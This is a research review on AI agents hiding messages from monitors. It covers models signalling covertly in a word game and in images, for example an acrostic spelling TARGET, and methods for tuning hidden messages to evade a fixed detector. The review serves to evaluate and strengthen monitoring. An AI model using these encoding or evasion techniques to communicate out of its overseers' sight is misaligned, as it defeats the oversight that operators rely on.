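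The models play each pair of words twice, with a different target each time, and succeed only if the Receiver is right both times. This rule stops a Receiver from scoring well just because it prefers one word. If it picks the first word with probability a, whatever the descriptions contain, its probability of being right both times is

a(1 − a)

That is 25 per cent for a coin flip, 9 per cent if a is 0.9, and zero if the Receiver always picks the first word. The chance level of 25 per cent is therefore the highest score for a Receiver that ignores the descriptions. A lower score may reflect only a strong preference for one word.

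Shirnin and Kudelya used 300 word pairs, with 100 each of near-synonyms (such as "area" and "region"), abstract words and concrete words. The kind of word made little difference for most models. Shirnin and Kudelya first let the Senders signal however they liked, then told them to avoid obviously revealing the target to an outsider and had another model, the Inspector, check the descriptions. The last column of the table counts a pair as a failure if the Inspector flagged it.

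| Model | Free to signal | Told to be covert | Covert and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.00% | 96.33% | 91.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.67% | 65.00% | 64.00% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.33% | 53.67% | 38.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.67% | 39.00% | 36.67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.67% | 39.00% | 36.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.33% | 24.00% | 23.33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.00% | 8.67% | 4.67% |

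The first column is weak evidence about concealment, because many Senders simply wrote that one of the words was the target. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 98.33 to 23.33 per cent, but it might have scored much higher with a limit above 2,500 tokens. It often ran out of tokens while still reconsidering how to hide its signal, and Shirnin and Kudelya counted unfinished answers as failures.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is good evidence that two instances of a model can communicate without agreeing on a scheme. If the two rounds of each pair are independent, its score of 91.67 per cent means about 96 per cent of single rounds succeeded. For gpt-oss-120b, the same calculation gives 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

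The result is much weaker evidence that such messages can get past a monitor. The Inspector was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with instructions to act as a casual observer and flag only explicit pointers to one of the words. In one round, Gemini described custard as "Tasty and rich, golden English treat." The first letters spell TARGET. The Receiver detected this, but the Inspector let it through, as its instructions required. Shirnin and Kudelya acknowledge that this kind of signal could reasonably count as explicit.

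Gemini succeeded on 289 pairs when told to be covert, and the Inspector flagged only 14 of them. A monitor that knew about the game and looked for patterns would probably have caught more. Its false alarms would matter too, but the experiment didn't measure a false-positive rate for ordinary descriptions. The Inspector read only descriptions by Senders that were trying to signal.

Some weaker models appeared to communicate without a working scheme. In one round, a Sender tried to signal by counting letters and words, but its rule did not single out the target. The Receiver ignored the rule and reached the right answer by connecting the word "round" with "sunfish". Shirnin and Kudelya suggest that trying to hide a signal may change the style of the target's description, and that the Receiver may recognise the change. They did not test this, and a Receiver choosing between two words will often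 be right by luck.

### Messages hidden in pictures

Luck matters much less when the hidden message is a whole sentence. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, fifty short messages to hide in pictures, without suggesting how. Fable draws by writing code that lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours. The researchers then gave a new instance of Fable a screenshot of each picture, without the code, and asked whether it contained a message and what the message was.

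One picture shows forty stars above a mountain lake. Each star's vertical position stands for a letter or a space, and the stars are read from left to right. A space is 30, A is 35, B is 40 and so on, with larger numbers further down. The first four stars are at 130, 70, 55 and 30, which spells "THE" and a space, and all forty spell "THE MONSTER ACTS ON THE MOONSHINE MODULE". With 27 possible positions for each star, the stars can carry about 190 bits.

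Dellinger (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*, reports that Fable recovered 39 of its own 50 messages and GPT-6 Astra recovered 44 of them. Clubic's *Une IA d'Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles* reports that Fable read 42 of the 50 messages that Astra hid.

A difference of five pictures is too small to show that Astra reads Fable's pictures better than Fable does, although Clubic describes the result that way. The evidence is strongest if the models disagreed on only those five pictures, all of which Astra read and Fable did not. Even then, if the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and all five would favour the same one about 6 per cent of the time.

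Fable's encoding methods were fairly predictable. Kezin and colleagues found five families of encoding, but 33 of the 50 pictures used height, and 23 of those showed a city skyline at night in which each building stood for a letter. Clubic reports that Astra used Morse code in 18 pictures and never used height when given the same instructions as Fable.

Each model could still read most of the other's pictures. The receiver did not have to prefer the same scheme as the sender because it could work out the rule from the picture. In the lake scene, Fable wrote a program to measure the stars and noticed that every vertical position was a multiple of five. Real stars don't line up like that, so the regularity showed where to look. The receiver of a keyless message only needs to find a pattern in the picture, and a monitor can take the same measurements.

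The receivers had help that a monitor might lack. Dellinger says the researchers explicitly told them to look for hidden messages and let them use Python to analyse the pictures. Clubic describes slightly more neutral instructions, which raised the possibility of a message but told the model not to assume there was one. In both accounts, the 78 and 88 per cent recovery rates are for a reader that has a reason to look. They don't include a false-positive rate on ordinary pictures, which an operator would need before using such a reader as a monitor.

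Some failures may have nothing to do with inference. Clubic reports that most of the colour codes were lost in the screenshot, although messages encoded in the heights of objects usually survived.

A shared key would make the test much harder for a monitor. *Assemblage* (Jois, Ruiz and Kaptchuk, 2026) describes a system that gets messages past censors by hiding them in AI-generated pictures on public forums. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and an outsider without it should not be able to read or detect the message. These pictures and Fable's skylines would both test "messages hidden in images", but a monitor could get 88 per cent on the skylines by careful measurement and do no better than guessing on the keyed pictures.

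### What agreeing on a scheme adds

Sender and receiver can also agree on a scheme in advance without sharing any random numbers. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) includes this case. It found that leading models of the time could not hide even short messages from a monitor under ordinary conditions, but could succeed with extra help, such as an agreed encoding scheme and a scratchpad that the monitor did not read.

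A shared key lets the sender use a much fainter pattern, because the receiver already knows the rule. Without a key, the pattern must be clear enough for the receiver to find unaided, and a monitor may find it too. Tests with keyless messages may therefore overstate how well a monitor would do against agents that have had a chance to agree on a key.

The agreed scheme works as a key only while the monitor doesn't know it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a tester should assume that the monitor will find out, perhaps because the agents discuss the scheme in a log that somebody reads. The tester can measure how much the secrecy matters by scoring the same texts before and after describing the scheme to the monitor, resetting the threshold each time. If recall rises from, say, 10 to 95 per cent, the messages were hard to find only because the scheme was unfamiliar. If it stays at 10 per cent, either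 the scheme itself hides them well or the monitor can't apply what it was told.

### Could a copy of the receiver read every keyless message?

Developers might hope to recover keyless messages by using the receiver's own model as the monitor. A receiver's answer depends on the text, its context (its instructions and any other input) and its weights (the numbers learned in training). A monitor with the same text, context and weights has the same probability of giving each possible answer, so it will recover hidden messages as often as the receiver does.

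In the word game, the Receiver's results show how well such a monitor could do. A third instance of Gemini 3.1 Pro with the Receiver's instructions would name the target correctly in both rounds for about 96 per cent of pairs, including nearly all those that the Inspector passed. Some monitors could therefore detect these signals, which the Inspector missed because it was a different model with different instructions.

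The argument is sound when all its conditions hold, but an operator will often be unable to meet them.

A monitor may not look for a message unless something prompts it to. Dellinger reports that a user of the social network X had to give Fable and Astra quite leading prompts before they found the sentence in the starry sky, although both could read such pictures when asked. An operator could tell the monitor to search every text, but this takes computing time, and a monitor that expects hidden messages may report them in texts that contain none.

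The monitor may also be weaker than the receiver, since operators often choose a small, cheap model to read large amounts of output. Shirnin and Kudelya used 30 word pairs to test how well models read each other's covert signals. The table shows the share of pairs that each receiver got right.

| Sender | Gemini 3.1 Pro as Receiver | gpt-oss-120b as Receiver | Qwen 3.6 Plus as Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
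| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 70% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Shirnin and Kudelya conclude that models communicate better with instances of themselves, but their comparison exaggerates this advantage and can't show its real size. They had chosen the 30 pairs because all three models had already succeeded on them with their own instances, so the three scores of 100 per cent were certain. On the full set of 300 pairs, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.6 Plus each succeeded with their own instances, without being flagged, on less than 40 per cent. The comparison does show that a different model can read a good share of the signals, and Gemini was the best at reading the other two models' messages.

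An agent's context is harder to copy than its weights. Motwani and colleagues distinguish an agent's global knowledge, which is held in its weights, from its local knowledge, which comes from its input. A monitor built on the same model has only the global knowledge. Suppose two agents read the same project file yesterday, and one now writes "this is like the March invoice" to mean that a password has changed. The other can work this out from the file, but a fresh copy of the model without the file would interpret the message as an ordinary remark about an invoice. The agents never agreed on a code, but the file serves as a key because the monitor doesn't have it. A developer who runs both agents can give the monitor their full records. If the second agent belongs to another company, the developer probably can't provide that agent's records.

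Whether a message is keyless depends partly on what the monitor has, which affects how researchers should label their tests. The same text can be keyless for a monitor that has the agents' records but keyed for one that doesn't.

Even an exact copy of the receiver, with the same context, may be able to decode a message but not to tell whether one was sent. The Receiver in the word game knows that one word is the target, so it names a word every time, and would do so even if both descriptions were innocent. The monitor therefore can't tell from the answer alone whether the descriptions contain a signal, and a one-bit message contains nothing else to check.

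Longer messages are easier to confirm because a longer random string of letters is less likely to make sense. There are about 4,000 four-letter English words and 456,976 possible strings of four letters, so about one random string in 114 is a word. If a monitor tries a hundred ways of reading an innocent text and each produces four random letters, the chance of finding at least one word is 58 per cent. A monitor that reports every word it finds would raise too many false alarms. A readable sentence of forty characters is practically impossible to produce by accident, so finding one is strong evidence that somebody put it there.

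A monitor that copies the receiver also copies its mistakes. In another version of the word game, Shirnin and Kudelya told the Sender to mislead the Receiver, which still treated the signal as honest. Gemini's covert Senders steered the Receiver to the wrong word in all 30 pairs. A monitor that copied the Receiver would have been wrong too, but it might still have been right to suspect a signal. An operator should therefore be less confident in what a monitor decodes than in the presence of a message.

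Monitors can also find keyless messages by watching the receiver's actions. Clubic quotes Kezin and colleagues as saying that the decoding is obvious to anyone who monitors the model's tool calls (its requests to run programs or open files). For example, a model that writes code to measure every star in a picture is clearly looking for hidden information. Watching tool calls could also expose keyed messages if the receiver has to run a program to decode them.

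Some models may not need the tools. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) wrote out the colour values of a small picture as a long list of numbers, without its width or height, and told Astra to use no tools except to read the file. Astra correctly guessed that the picture was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. It also succeeded when they changed the width. These were informal tests with a widely available picture that the model may have seen in training, and recognising a card is easier than reading forty exact positions. But if models can do this analysis internally, a record of tool calls won't show all of the decoding.

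## What does it show when messages are tuned to slip past one fixed monitor?

If a monitor catches every message in an ordinary test, its developers don't learn where it fails. To find out, testers can keep altering messages until the monitor misses one that the receiver can still decode. Schulz and colleagues did something similar with reinforcement learning, rewarding models for unsuspicious answers. A message tuned this way proves that the monitor can fail, but it may not prove much else, because a search against one monitor finds that monitor's accidental mistakes as well as better ways of hiding messages.

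### Two goals in one search

The testers want the receiver to recover the payload and the monitor to give the text a low score. Write R for the share of the payload that the receiver recovers, S for the monitor's suspicion score on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ for the weight the testers put on that score. They look for the variant that maximises

R − λS

Suppose each variant's total is the fraction of the payload it delivers minus λ times the monitor's score. One variant delivers the whole payload with a score of 0.8, and another delivers 90 per cent of it with a score of 0.3. If λ is 1, the totals are 0.2 and 0.6, so the second variant ranks higher. If λ is 5, the totals are −3 and −0.6, and an innocent text with a score of 0.05 ranks above both at −0.25, although it carries no message. Ghanem avoids this problem by requiring a minimum payload and then minimising the monitor's score.

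### Twenty tries at a 95 per cent monitor

Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of the messages made with some scheme, and its misses are pure chance. If testers try 20 variants, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

With 100 variants, the chance that at least one gets past the monitor is over 99 per cent. The testers could then present that variant as a message that "evades the monitor", even though it got through because of the monitor's random errors and is no better hidden than the ones the monitor caught. A second monitor of equal quality, with independent errors, would still catch it 95 per cent of the time.

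But the same figures can arise when some variants really are better hidden. Suppose one variant in 20 is so well hidden that a monitor of this quality catches it only 19 per cent of the time, while it catches the others 99 per cent of the time. The average is still 95 per cent, and the chance that at least one of 20 random variants gets through is still 64 per cent. But about 81 per cent of the variants that get through are now the well-hidden kind, so the second monitor catches only 34 per cent of the variants the first one missed.

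The first monitor's overall results look the same in both cases, so the testers need the second monitor to tell the cases apart. They also need more than one surviving message. With ten, the second monitor would catch an average of nine or ten in the first case and three or four in the second.

The example also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. A tester can score thousands of variants in private, but an AI agent that had to send each one past a live monitor would set off an average of 19 alerts before its first success. The search therefore represents an agent that can practise against the monitor, for example because its training rewards low scores from it.

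### Checking what the search found

The testers must keep the second monitor out of the search. If they use it to choose among messages that got past the first, they have tuned the messages against both monitors and need a third. They should set the second monitor's threshold to give the same false-positive rate as the first's. The second monitor should also have a different design, because monitors built the same way are likely to make the same mistakes.

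New payloads help distinguish a good scheme from a lucky text. A search over first-letter messages might find an unusually smooth sentence that spells MEET, but the scheme may do much worse with other words. Testers can freeze the scheme, use it to hide new payloads, and give the resulting messages to both monitors.

| First monitor | Second monitor | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Catches the new messages | Catches the new messages | The search found a lucky text |
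| Misses them | Catches them | The first monitor has a blind spot |
| Misses them | Misses them | The scheme is better, or both monitors share a blind spot |

People should also read the surviving messages. The formula above doesn't require the text to make sense, so the winning variant may be gibberish. It may also state the payload openly in words that the monitor happens to overlook, which would show that the monitor missed open content, not hidden content.

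The last check is to retrain the monitor on the tuned messages and then search again for messages that evade it. Retraining alone shows only that the monitor can learn to catch the messages from the last search, not whether it would catch a family of messages held out of training. The new search shows whether the sender can find another weakness.

### What happened with images

Researchers who hide data in pictures ran into these problems years before anyone tested monitors for AI agents. They generally believed that a sender is safer choosing where to hide bits based on the picture's content than spreading them evenly. Schöttle and Böhme (2015), in *Game Theory and Adaptive Steganography*, pointed out that this belief had little evidence behind it, because researchers had only recently begun to test such schemes against an opponent who expects them.

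Tang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography*, tuned hidden messages against one particular detector, the field's term for a monitor. A JPEG file stores each small block of a picture as a set of whole numbers, and a sender can hide bits by raising or lowering some of them by one. A standard method, J-UNIWARD, rates how detectable each possible change would be, so that the sender mostly makes changes that are hard to detect. In a technique called adversarial embedding, Tang and colleagues adjusted some of these ratings so that the changes also tended to lower the detector's score. The detector was a 20-layer neural network, and they adjusted only as many ratings as they needed to make it classify the picture as having no hidden message.

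Ordinary and tuned messages carried the same payload. The table gives each detector's error at a payload of 0.4 bits per usable number in the file. The error is the average of the detector's miss rate and false-positive rate, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Detector | Error on ordinary messages | Error on tuned messages |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted network | 18.1% | 58.5% |
| GFR, not targeted | 30.4% | 35.3% |
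| DCTR, not targeted | 36.2% | 38.1% |
| Same network design, newly trained on each kind of message | 18.7% | 25.8% |

The targeted network missed 99.6 per cent of the tuned messages, compared with 18.7 per cent of the ordinary ones. This result alone overstates how hard the tuned messages are to detect, because the network missed only 24.2 per cent of them after it was retrained on tuned messages. Tuning added about 40 percentage points to the network's error, and retraining reduced that increase to about seven. The two other detectors did only slightly worse on tuned messages than on ordinary ones, but they were already weak and so had less accuracy to lose.

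Those seven points reflect a real improvement in hiding. The retrained network's error on tuned messages was about the same as its error on ordinary messages with a payload of 0.3 bits, so tuning let the sender hide a third more data at about the same risk of detection.

Heavier tuning removed this advantage. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues let the tuning affect half of the numbers in every picture, whether or not the picture needed it. The targeted network still missed 96.2 per cent of the messages, but a retrained network had an error of 18.7 per cent, the same as for ordinary messages. The tuning had exploited only the targeted network's quirks.

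Tang and colleagues then repeated the contest for five rounds. In each round, they trained a network on the previous round's messages, tuned new messages against it, and retrained the network on those. The network missed at least 97.6 per cent of the new messages before retraining and between 23 and 26 per cent afterwards, so whichever side adapted last had a large advantage. The messages did not become steadily harder to find, since the retrained network's error was 25.8 per cent in the first round and 23.2 per cent in the fifth.

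Developers partly decide whether the model or the monitor adapts last. If they train a model against a frozen monitor's scores, the model adapts last. They can reverse this by storing the model's output and checking it later with a newer monitor.

### Playing against every earlier detector

Other researchers treated the contest as a game and looked for its equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (2019) used this analysis to make detection more reliable. In *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game* (2021), Bernard, Bas and colleagues used a related idea to improve hiding.

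Their method keeps a collection F of all the detectors trained so far. If f(z) is the score that detector f gives to picture z, the sender looks for

min over z of ( max over f in F of f(z) )

This is the picture whose highest score from any detector in the collection is lowest. The researchers then train a new detector on pictures made this way, add it to the collection, and start the next round. The older detectors stay in the collection because a sender that only had to beat the newest one could go back to a trick that an older one already recognised. The 2021 paper reports that the procedure converges on an efficient hiding method if the collection contains a rich enough range of detectors and the sender has some way to avoid any single one.

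A year later, in *Backpack*, Bernard, Bas and colleagues (2022) described a serious flaw in their implementation. They had tuned the pictures with a method like Tang and colleagues', which can target only one detector at a time, so each new set of pictures fooled the newest detector but older detectors still caught them. Their replacement method, also called Backpack, tunes each picture against the whole collection of detectors. The table compares the two methods after seven rounds, using the same measure of error as before. The search used only detectors of the XuNet design.

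| Detector | Ordinary messages | Earlier tuning method | Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XuNet, used in the search | 7.5% | 22.0% | 47.6% |
| SrNet, kept out | 6.0% | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| DCTR, kept out | 16.2% | 26.7% | 32.9% |
| GFR, kept out | 10.0% | 25.8% | 31.5% |

The XuNet figure of 47.6 per cent is close to guessing, even though the researchers trained that detector after the seven rounds. SrNet, which has a different design, still classified more than 84 per cent of pictures correctly. A new detector of the same design is therefore a poor substitute for one of a different design.

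The held-out detectors also differ considerably from one another. The messages would seem twice as hard to detect to someone who tested only DCTR as to someone who tested only SrNet. The best detector is the most useful guide, because an operator with all four would choose it. SrNet was the best both before and after tuning, so tuning raised such an operator's error from 6.0 to 15.6 per cent.

In a later experiment, Bernard and colleagues added SrNet and a third neural network to the search. This made the search more demanding, but SrNet could no longer serve as an independent check, so they kept three other detectors out of the search to fill that role.

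The result also depends on the size of the payload. For JPEG files saved at the highest quality, the researchers used a specialised detector that looks at rounding errors. With a payload of 0.1 bits per usable number, it missed three of 5,000 messages and raised no false alarms. They considered this too hard to beat and reduced the payload to 0.01 bits. Four rounds of tuning then raised the detector's error from about 6 to 36 per cent. Tuning therefore defeated the detector at the smaller payload, but the sender then needs ten times as many pictures to deliver the same message.

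### Contests between AI agents and monitors

Similar contests have begun with language models. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) found that adaptive training defeated detectors that use a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), but that a redesigned test set restored detection.

Ghanem proposes a contest for groups of AI agents that belong to different companies. Some of the agents secretly coordinate, for instance on which of them should win an auction, and the monitor can see only their messages, tool calls and timing. In each round, an automated search revises the agents' encoding to lower the monitor's score while keeping the payload above a minimum. The search may use full knowledge of the monitor's design, but not the innocent examples used to set its threshold.

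Ghanem would report how detection changes from round to round instead of a single score. One summary is the average AUC over all rounds, and another is the number of rounds it takes the AUC to fall halfway from its starting value to chance. The results tables contain only placeholder figures, which show detection declining over eight rounds.

Ghanem describes the two sides as evolving together, but the written procedure changes only the encoding and never retrains the monitor. Following it exactly would mean running a long search against one fixed monitor, with the problems described above. The experiment would need to retrain the monitor in each round and, ideally, include a second monitor that the search never uses.

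The proposal also includes a limit on what any monitor can do with the records it sees:

recall ≤ F + √(ε/2)

Here F is the false-positive rate and ε is the divergence in Cachin's definition, measured in nats. If ε is 0.005, the square-root term is 0.05, so a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can have a recall of at most 6 per cent. Divergence adds up over independent messages, so for a monitor that judged 100 of them together, ε would be 0.5 and recall could be at most 51 per cent at the same false-positive rate.

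This limit helps explain why tuned messages sometimes fool other monitors. If tuning makes ε small enough, it defeats every monitor that sees the same records, including the one kept out of the search. But a search that only lowers one monitor's score may leave ε unchanged or raise it. Tang and colleagues found some sign that tuning does reduce ε. In the features that GFR examines, it reduced the statistical distance between innocent pictures and pictures with messages by about a fifth.

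### Worst case or quirk?

One view is that tuned messages estimate the worst case. A capable AI system that wanted to communicate secretly would also look for the monitor's weaknesses, so the monitor's recall on ordinary test messages overstates how many of that system's messages it would catch. The opposing view is that tuned messages show only the quirks of one monitor, and that testers could find quirks in any monitor if they searched long enough.

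The image experiments are evidence against treating a search result as the worst case. With the same payload, detector design and number of rounds, the earlier tuning method raised XuNet's error to 22.0 per cent and Backpack raised it to 47.6. The first figure was therefore far below the worst case, and a better search than Backpack might raise the error further. Computing power also limits the search. In the experiment with three network designs, tuning one picture took about 16 minutes by the third round. A search can prove that a monitor has a weakness, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out.

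The same experiments support much of the second view, since most of the damage to Tang and colleagues' targeted network disappeared after retraining. But a quirk is still dangerous if the sender can learn about it. A developer who rewards a model for low scores from a monitor gives the model feedback on that monitor's quirks, even if unintentionally. For that developer, the relevant figure is the monitor's recall on messages tuned against it, even if another monitor would have caught them.

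A sender that has had no feedback from the monitor or a similar one cannot deliberately exploit the monitor's quirks, so recall on messages tuned against a different monitor is a better guide to the risk. Both recall figures depend on how hard the testers searched, so testers need to report how many variants they tried. A monitor with 95 per cent recall would miss an average of one in 20 variants by chance alone.

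## Do monitors catch families of schemes they were never shown?

A sender that has had no feedback from a monitor may still use a scheme that the monitor's developers never thought of. Researchers can estimate how often such a scheme would evade the monitor by keeping a whole family of schemes out of its development and then testing it on that family. Repeating this for each family is called a leave-one-family-out test.

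### Leaving out one family at a time

Suppose a researcher has messages from eight families. She trains the monitor on seven of them and keeps the eighth out of both its prompt and the data used to set its threshold. Then she measures recall on the eighth family and the false-positive rate on fresh innocent texts. She repeats this with each family left out in turn, which gives her eight recall figures.

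A researcher who holds out one of eight families to test a monitor can safely set the monitor's threshold on innocent texts alone. If she instead picks the threshold that maximises F1, she needs messages with payloads, and these must come from the other seven families. The same applies to smaller choices, such as the prompt. If she tries ten prompts and keeps the one that works best on the held-out family, she has used that family to build the monitor, so it no longer counts as unseen.

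Low recall on the eighth family could mean that the monitor needed examples of it, or that the family is hard for any monitor to detect. Training another monitor on all eight families and testing it on new messages from the eighth can distinguish the two. If recall is 30 per cent without examples and 35 per cent with them, the family is hard to detect regardless. If recall rises from 30 to 90 per cent, the monitor needed the examples.

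### Why new keys and topics are not enough

Many tests do not withhold a whole family of schemes from training. Yi and colleagues trained a separate detector for each combination of hiding method, payload size and text collection, using 70 per cent of the texts for training and 30 per cent for testing. Each detector was therefore trained on more than 6,000 messages made with the same method and language model as the test messages. Its accuracy measures how well it recognised new messages of a kind it had been trained on.

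Testing a monitor on held-out keys doesn't show whether it can catch a new family of schemes. Suppose a monitor is trained on a thousand answers in which bold words carry a payload, each with a different key. A new key changes which words are bold, but the answer still has bold words scattered through it, so the monitor will probably catch it. That result would show that the monitor hadn't just memorised one key, but not whether it would notice the same payload encoded in double spaces.

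A change within a family of schemes can be a weak test of a monitor, as Bauer, Howes and colleagues (2021) show in *Passing Covert Messages on Public Platforms*. Their program encrypts a message and hides it in posts for the social network Mastodon, using arithmetic coding and the smallest version of GPT-2. They trained a detector on posts written at a sampling temperature of 0.9 and tested it at other temperatures. Its AUC was 0.795 at 0.9, 0.798 at 0.7, 0.81 at 1.0 and 0.971 at 3.0. None of the new temperatures made detection harder, and the highest made it much easier, presumably because the posts became so random.

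Ghanem criticises *Audit the Whisper*, an earlier study of colluding agents, for adapting only within a fixed family of schemes. Ghanem's own plan forbids training and test messages from sharing an encoding.

### How a held-out family leaks back in

A monitor can learn about the eighth family even if none of that family's messages are in the training set, most obviously from the prompt. Researchers often use a language model as a monitor without training it, so they provide most of the help in the prompt. Unlike a general warning about hidden content, the prompt "look for hidden content, such as odd spacing or Base64" reveals two families.

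Information can also leak, less obviously, through shared cover texts. If a researcher hides payloads in the same 200 answers with all eight schemes, the monitor trains on seven encoded versions of each answer before being tested on the eighth. A synonym message may differ from the original by only a few words, so the monitor can recognise the answer and flag it without detecting the payload. If the researcher then measures false positives on different answers, this mistake won't raise the measured rate. She can prevent the leak by dividing the original answers into training and test groups before encoding them, and keeping every version of an answer in the same group. *Simple Algorithmic Modifications for Improving Blind Steganalysis Performance* (Schwamberger and Franz, 2010) describes a related problem with images, where arbitrarily splitting pairs of clean and altered pictures distorts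 a detector's training.

The same model may also generate the messages for all eight schemes. Bauer and colleagues' results suggest how much this can matter. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Mastodon news posts, then trained one detector on encoded posts from this fine-tuned model and another on encoded posts from the original GPT-2. They tested both detectors on the same posts from the fine-tuned model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, recall was 22.1 per cent for the first detector and 7.4 per cent for the second. The hiding method was the same, so about two-thirds of the first detector's recall depended on having seen the right generator's posts in training. If one model writes the messages for all eight families, and people write the innocent texts, the monitor may do well on the eighth family because it recognises that model's style.

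A language-model monitor is hard to test on schemes that were absent from its training. Books and websites describe first-letter messages, Base64 and invisible characters, so the model's pretraining (its initial training on a large collection of text) almost certainly covered them. Leaving them out of the prompt doesn't undo that training. A researcher can write new schemes after the model's training data ends and keep them private, though they may still resemble published ones. A small classifier trained only on the researcher's own examples doesn't have this problem. Training on published schemes makes a monitor more useful to an operator, since AI systems may use those schemes too. But a good score on them is weak evidence that the monitor would catch schemes absent from its training.

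### Where does one family end?

The result also depends on how the researcher groups schemes into families. So far, a family has meant schemes that hide the payload in the same feature of the text, but she could instead group schemes by the trace they leave or by who designed them. The table applies all three rules to schemes from earlier sections.

| Scheme | Feature that carries the payload | Main trace | Designer of this version |
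|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and italic words | Formatting | Unusual layout | Schulz and colleagues |
| Invisible characters | Formatting | Unusual characters | Dimgba and Williams |
| First letters of sentences | Word choice | Improbable wording | Karpov |
| Synonym swaps | Word choice | Improbable wording | Dimgba and Williams |
| Rank method | Sampling | Improbable wording | Dimgba and Williams |

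Each rule divides the five schemes into three families, but the families are different, so the same monitor design can pass under one rule and fail under the other. If the researcher groups schemes by feature and holds out sampling, the monitor can learn to flag improbable wording from first letters and synonym swaps, and then catch the rank messages. If she groups them by trace, she holds out all three of those schemes together. The monitor then learns only about layout and characters, and will probably miss the rank messages.

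Grouping schemes by designer helps to remove the effect of habits that have nothing to do with the payload, since one team's schemes may share software, message lengths and a way of choosing cover texts. *Universal Image Steganalytic Method* reports a test across designers for images. The detector's developers trained it on a hiding algorithm they had designed themselves, then tested it on other algorithms, including the well-known F5.

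Grouping by trace is usually the strictest rule, because it removes the clues most likely to carry over. It is also the hardest to apply, since a researcher may not know every trace a scheme leaves. She may not even know which feature carries the payload, because models don't always hide a message in the pattern they were told to use. Once she has checked the messages, she can run the test under more than one grouping rule without writing new messages.

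### Eight families are only eight observations

Before testing, the researcher has to decide what counts as catching a family. She might require a recall of at least 80 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Suppose the monitor meets this standard for all eight held-out families. The 95 per cent upper bound p on the share of families it would miss then follows from the same formula as for messages:

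(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

A perfect result is therefore compatible with missing nearly a third of families.

Testing more messages from the same eight families doesn't lower the 31 per cent upper bound on the share of families the monitor would miss, because the researcher has still seen only eight families. With 1,000 messages per family and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate for messages from those families is about 0.04 per cent. If the monitor misses one of the eight families, the upper bound for families rises to about 47 per cent. Getting it below 10 per cent would take 29 families without a miss, and below 5 per cent would take 59.

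Even these bounds hold only if new families are drawn in the same way as the old ones, which may not be true of schemes nobody has designed yet. The calculation also treats the eight results as independent, but in a leave-one-family-out test they come from eight monitors that share most of their training data. The deployed monitor is usually trained on all eight families, so it has not itself been tested on an unseen one.

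Researchers should report a monitor's recall on its worst family beside the mean, because the mean can hide a family that the monitor nearly always misses. If recall is 95 per cent on seven families and 5 per cent on the eighth, the mean is about 84 per cent. The monitor would catch about 84 per cent of messages from a sender that picks a family at random for each message, but only 5 per cent from a sender that always uses the eighth. Models can have such preferences. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 used height for most of the messages it hid in pictures.

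The lowest measured recall is partly due to luck, however. If the true recall were 80 per cent for each of eight families, and each were tested with 50 messages, the lowest measured recall would average about 72 per cent. Testing the worst family again with new messages shows whether it is really a weak point.

### Unseen algorithms and unseen cameras

Image researchers have worked on unseen schemes for much longer. *A review on blind detection for image steganography* (2008) defines blind steganalysis as detecting hidden messages when the embedding algorithm, the image equivalent of a scheme, is unknown. Wu et al. (2016) wrote in *New Blind Steganalysis Framework Combining Image Retrieval and Outlier Detection* that modern detectors could be extremely accurate, but only if their users had information such as the embedding algorithm.

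One response was to train a detector only on clean images and have it flag anything too different. Such a detector needs no examples of hidden messages, so in principle every hiding algorithm is equally new to it. Lyu and Farid took this approach in *Steganalysis Using Color Wavelet Statistics and One-Class Support Vector Machines* and found that it greatly simplified training, since they no longer had to make a set of altered images. In 2008 Tomáš Pevný and Jessica Fridrich studied the approach under the name novelty detection.

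It is hard to decide how far an image must be from the innocent examples to count as new. Rodriguez, Peterson and Agaian (2007), in *Steganography anomaly detection using simple one-class classification*, compared two ways of drawing this boundary. The Parzen window, which judges an image by how many innocent examples lie close to it, did better. They thought this was probably because it generalised less. A tight boundary makes altered images less likely to pass as innocent, but it also makes the detector more likely to flag innocent images of a kind missing from the sample.

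Another response is to train detectors on as many algorithms as possible. In *Detection of Diversified Stego Sources with CNNs*, Butora and Fridrich explored several designs, including one that separated clean images from altered images of every kind and another that also tried to identify the algorithm. Such detectors can cover many known methods, but they are still trained only on examples of those methods.

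Image researchers also found that a detector can fail on a familiar algorithm because the pictures are unfamiliar. Its errors increase when it is trained on images from one source and tested on images from another, a problem that Beneš, Hofer and Böhme call cover-source mismatch in *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation on the Cover-Source Mismatch Error*. The source includes the software that compresses and decompresses the file, which Beneš and colleagues studied. It also includes the camera sensor, its light sensitivity, the later processing and the subject of the picture, which Giboulot, Bas and colleagues (2022) varied in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*.

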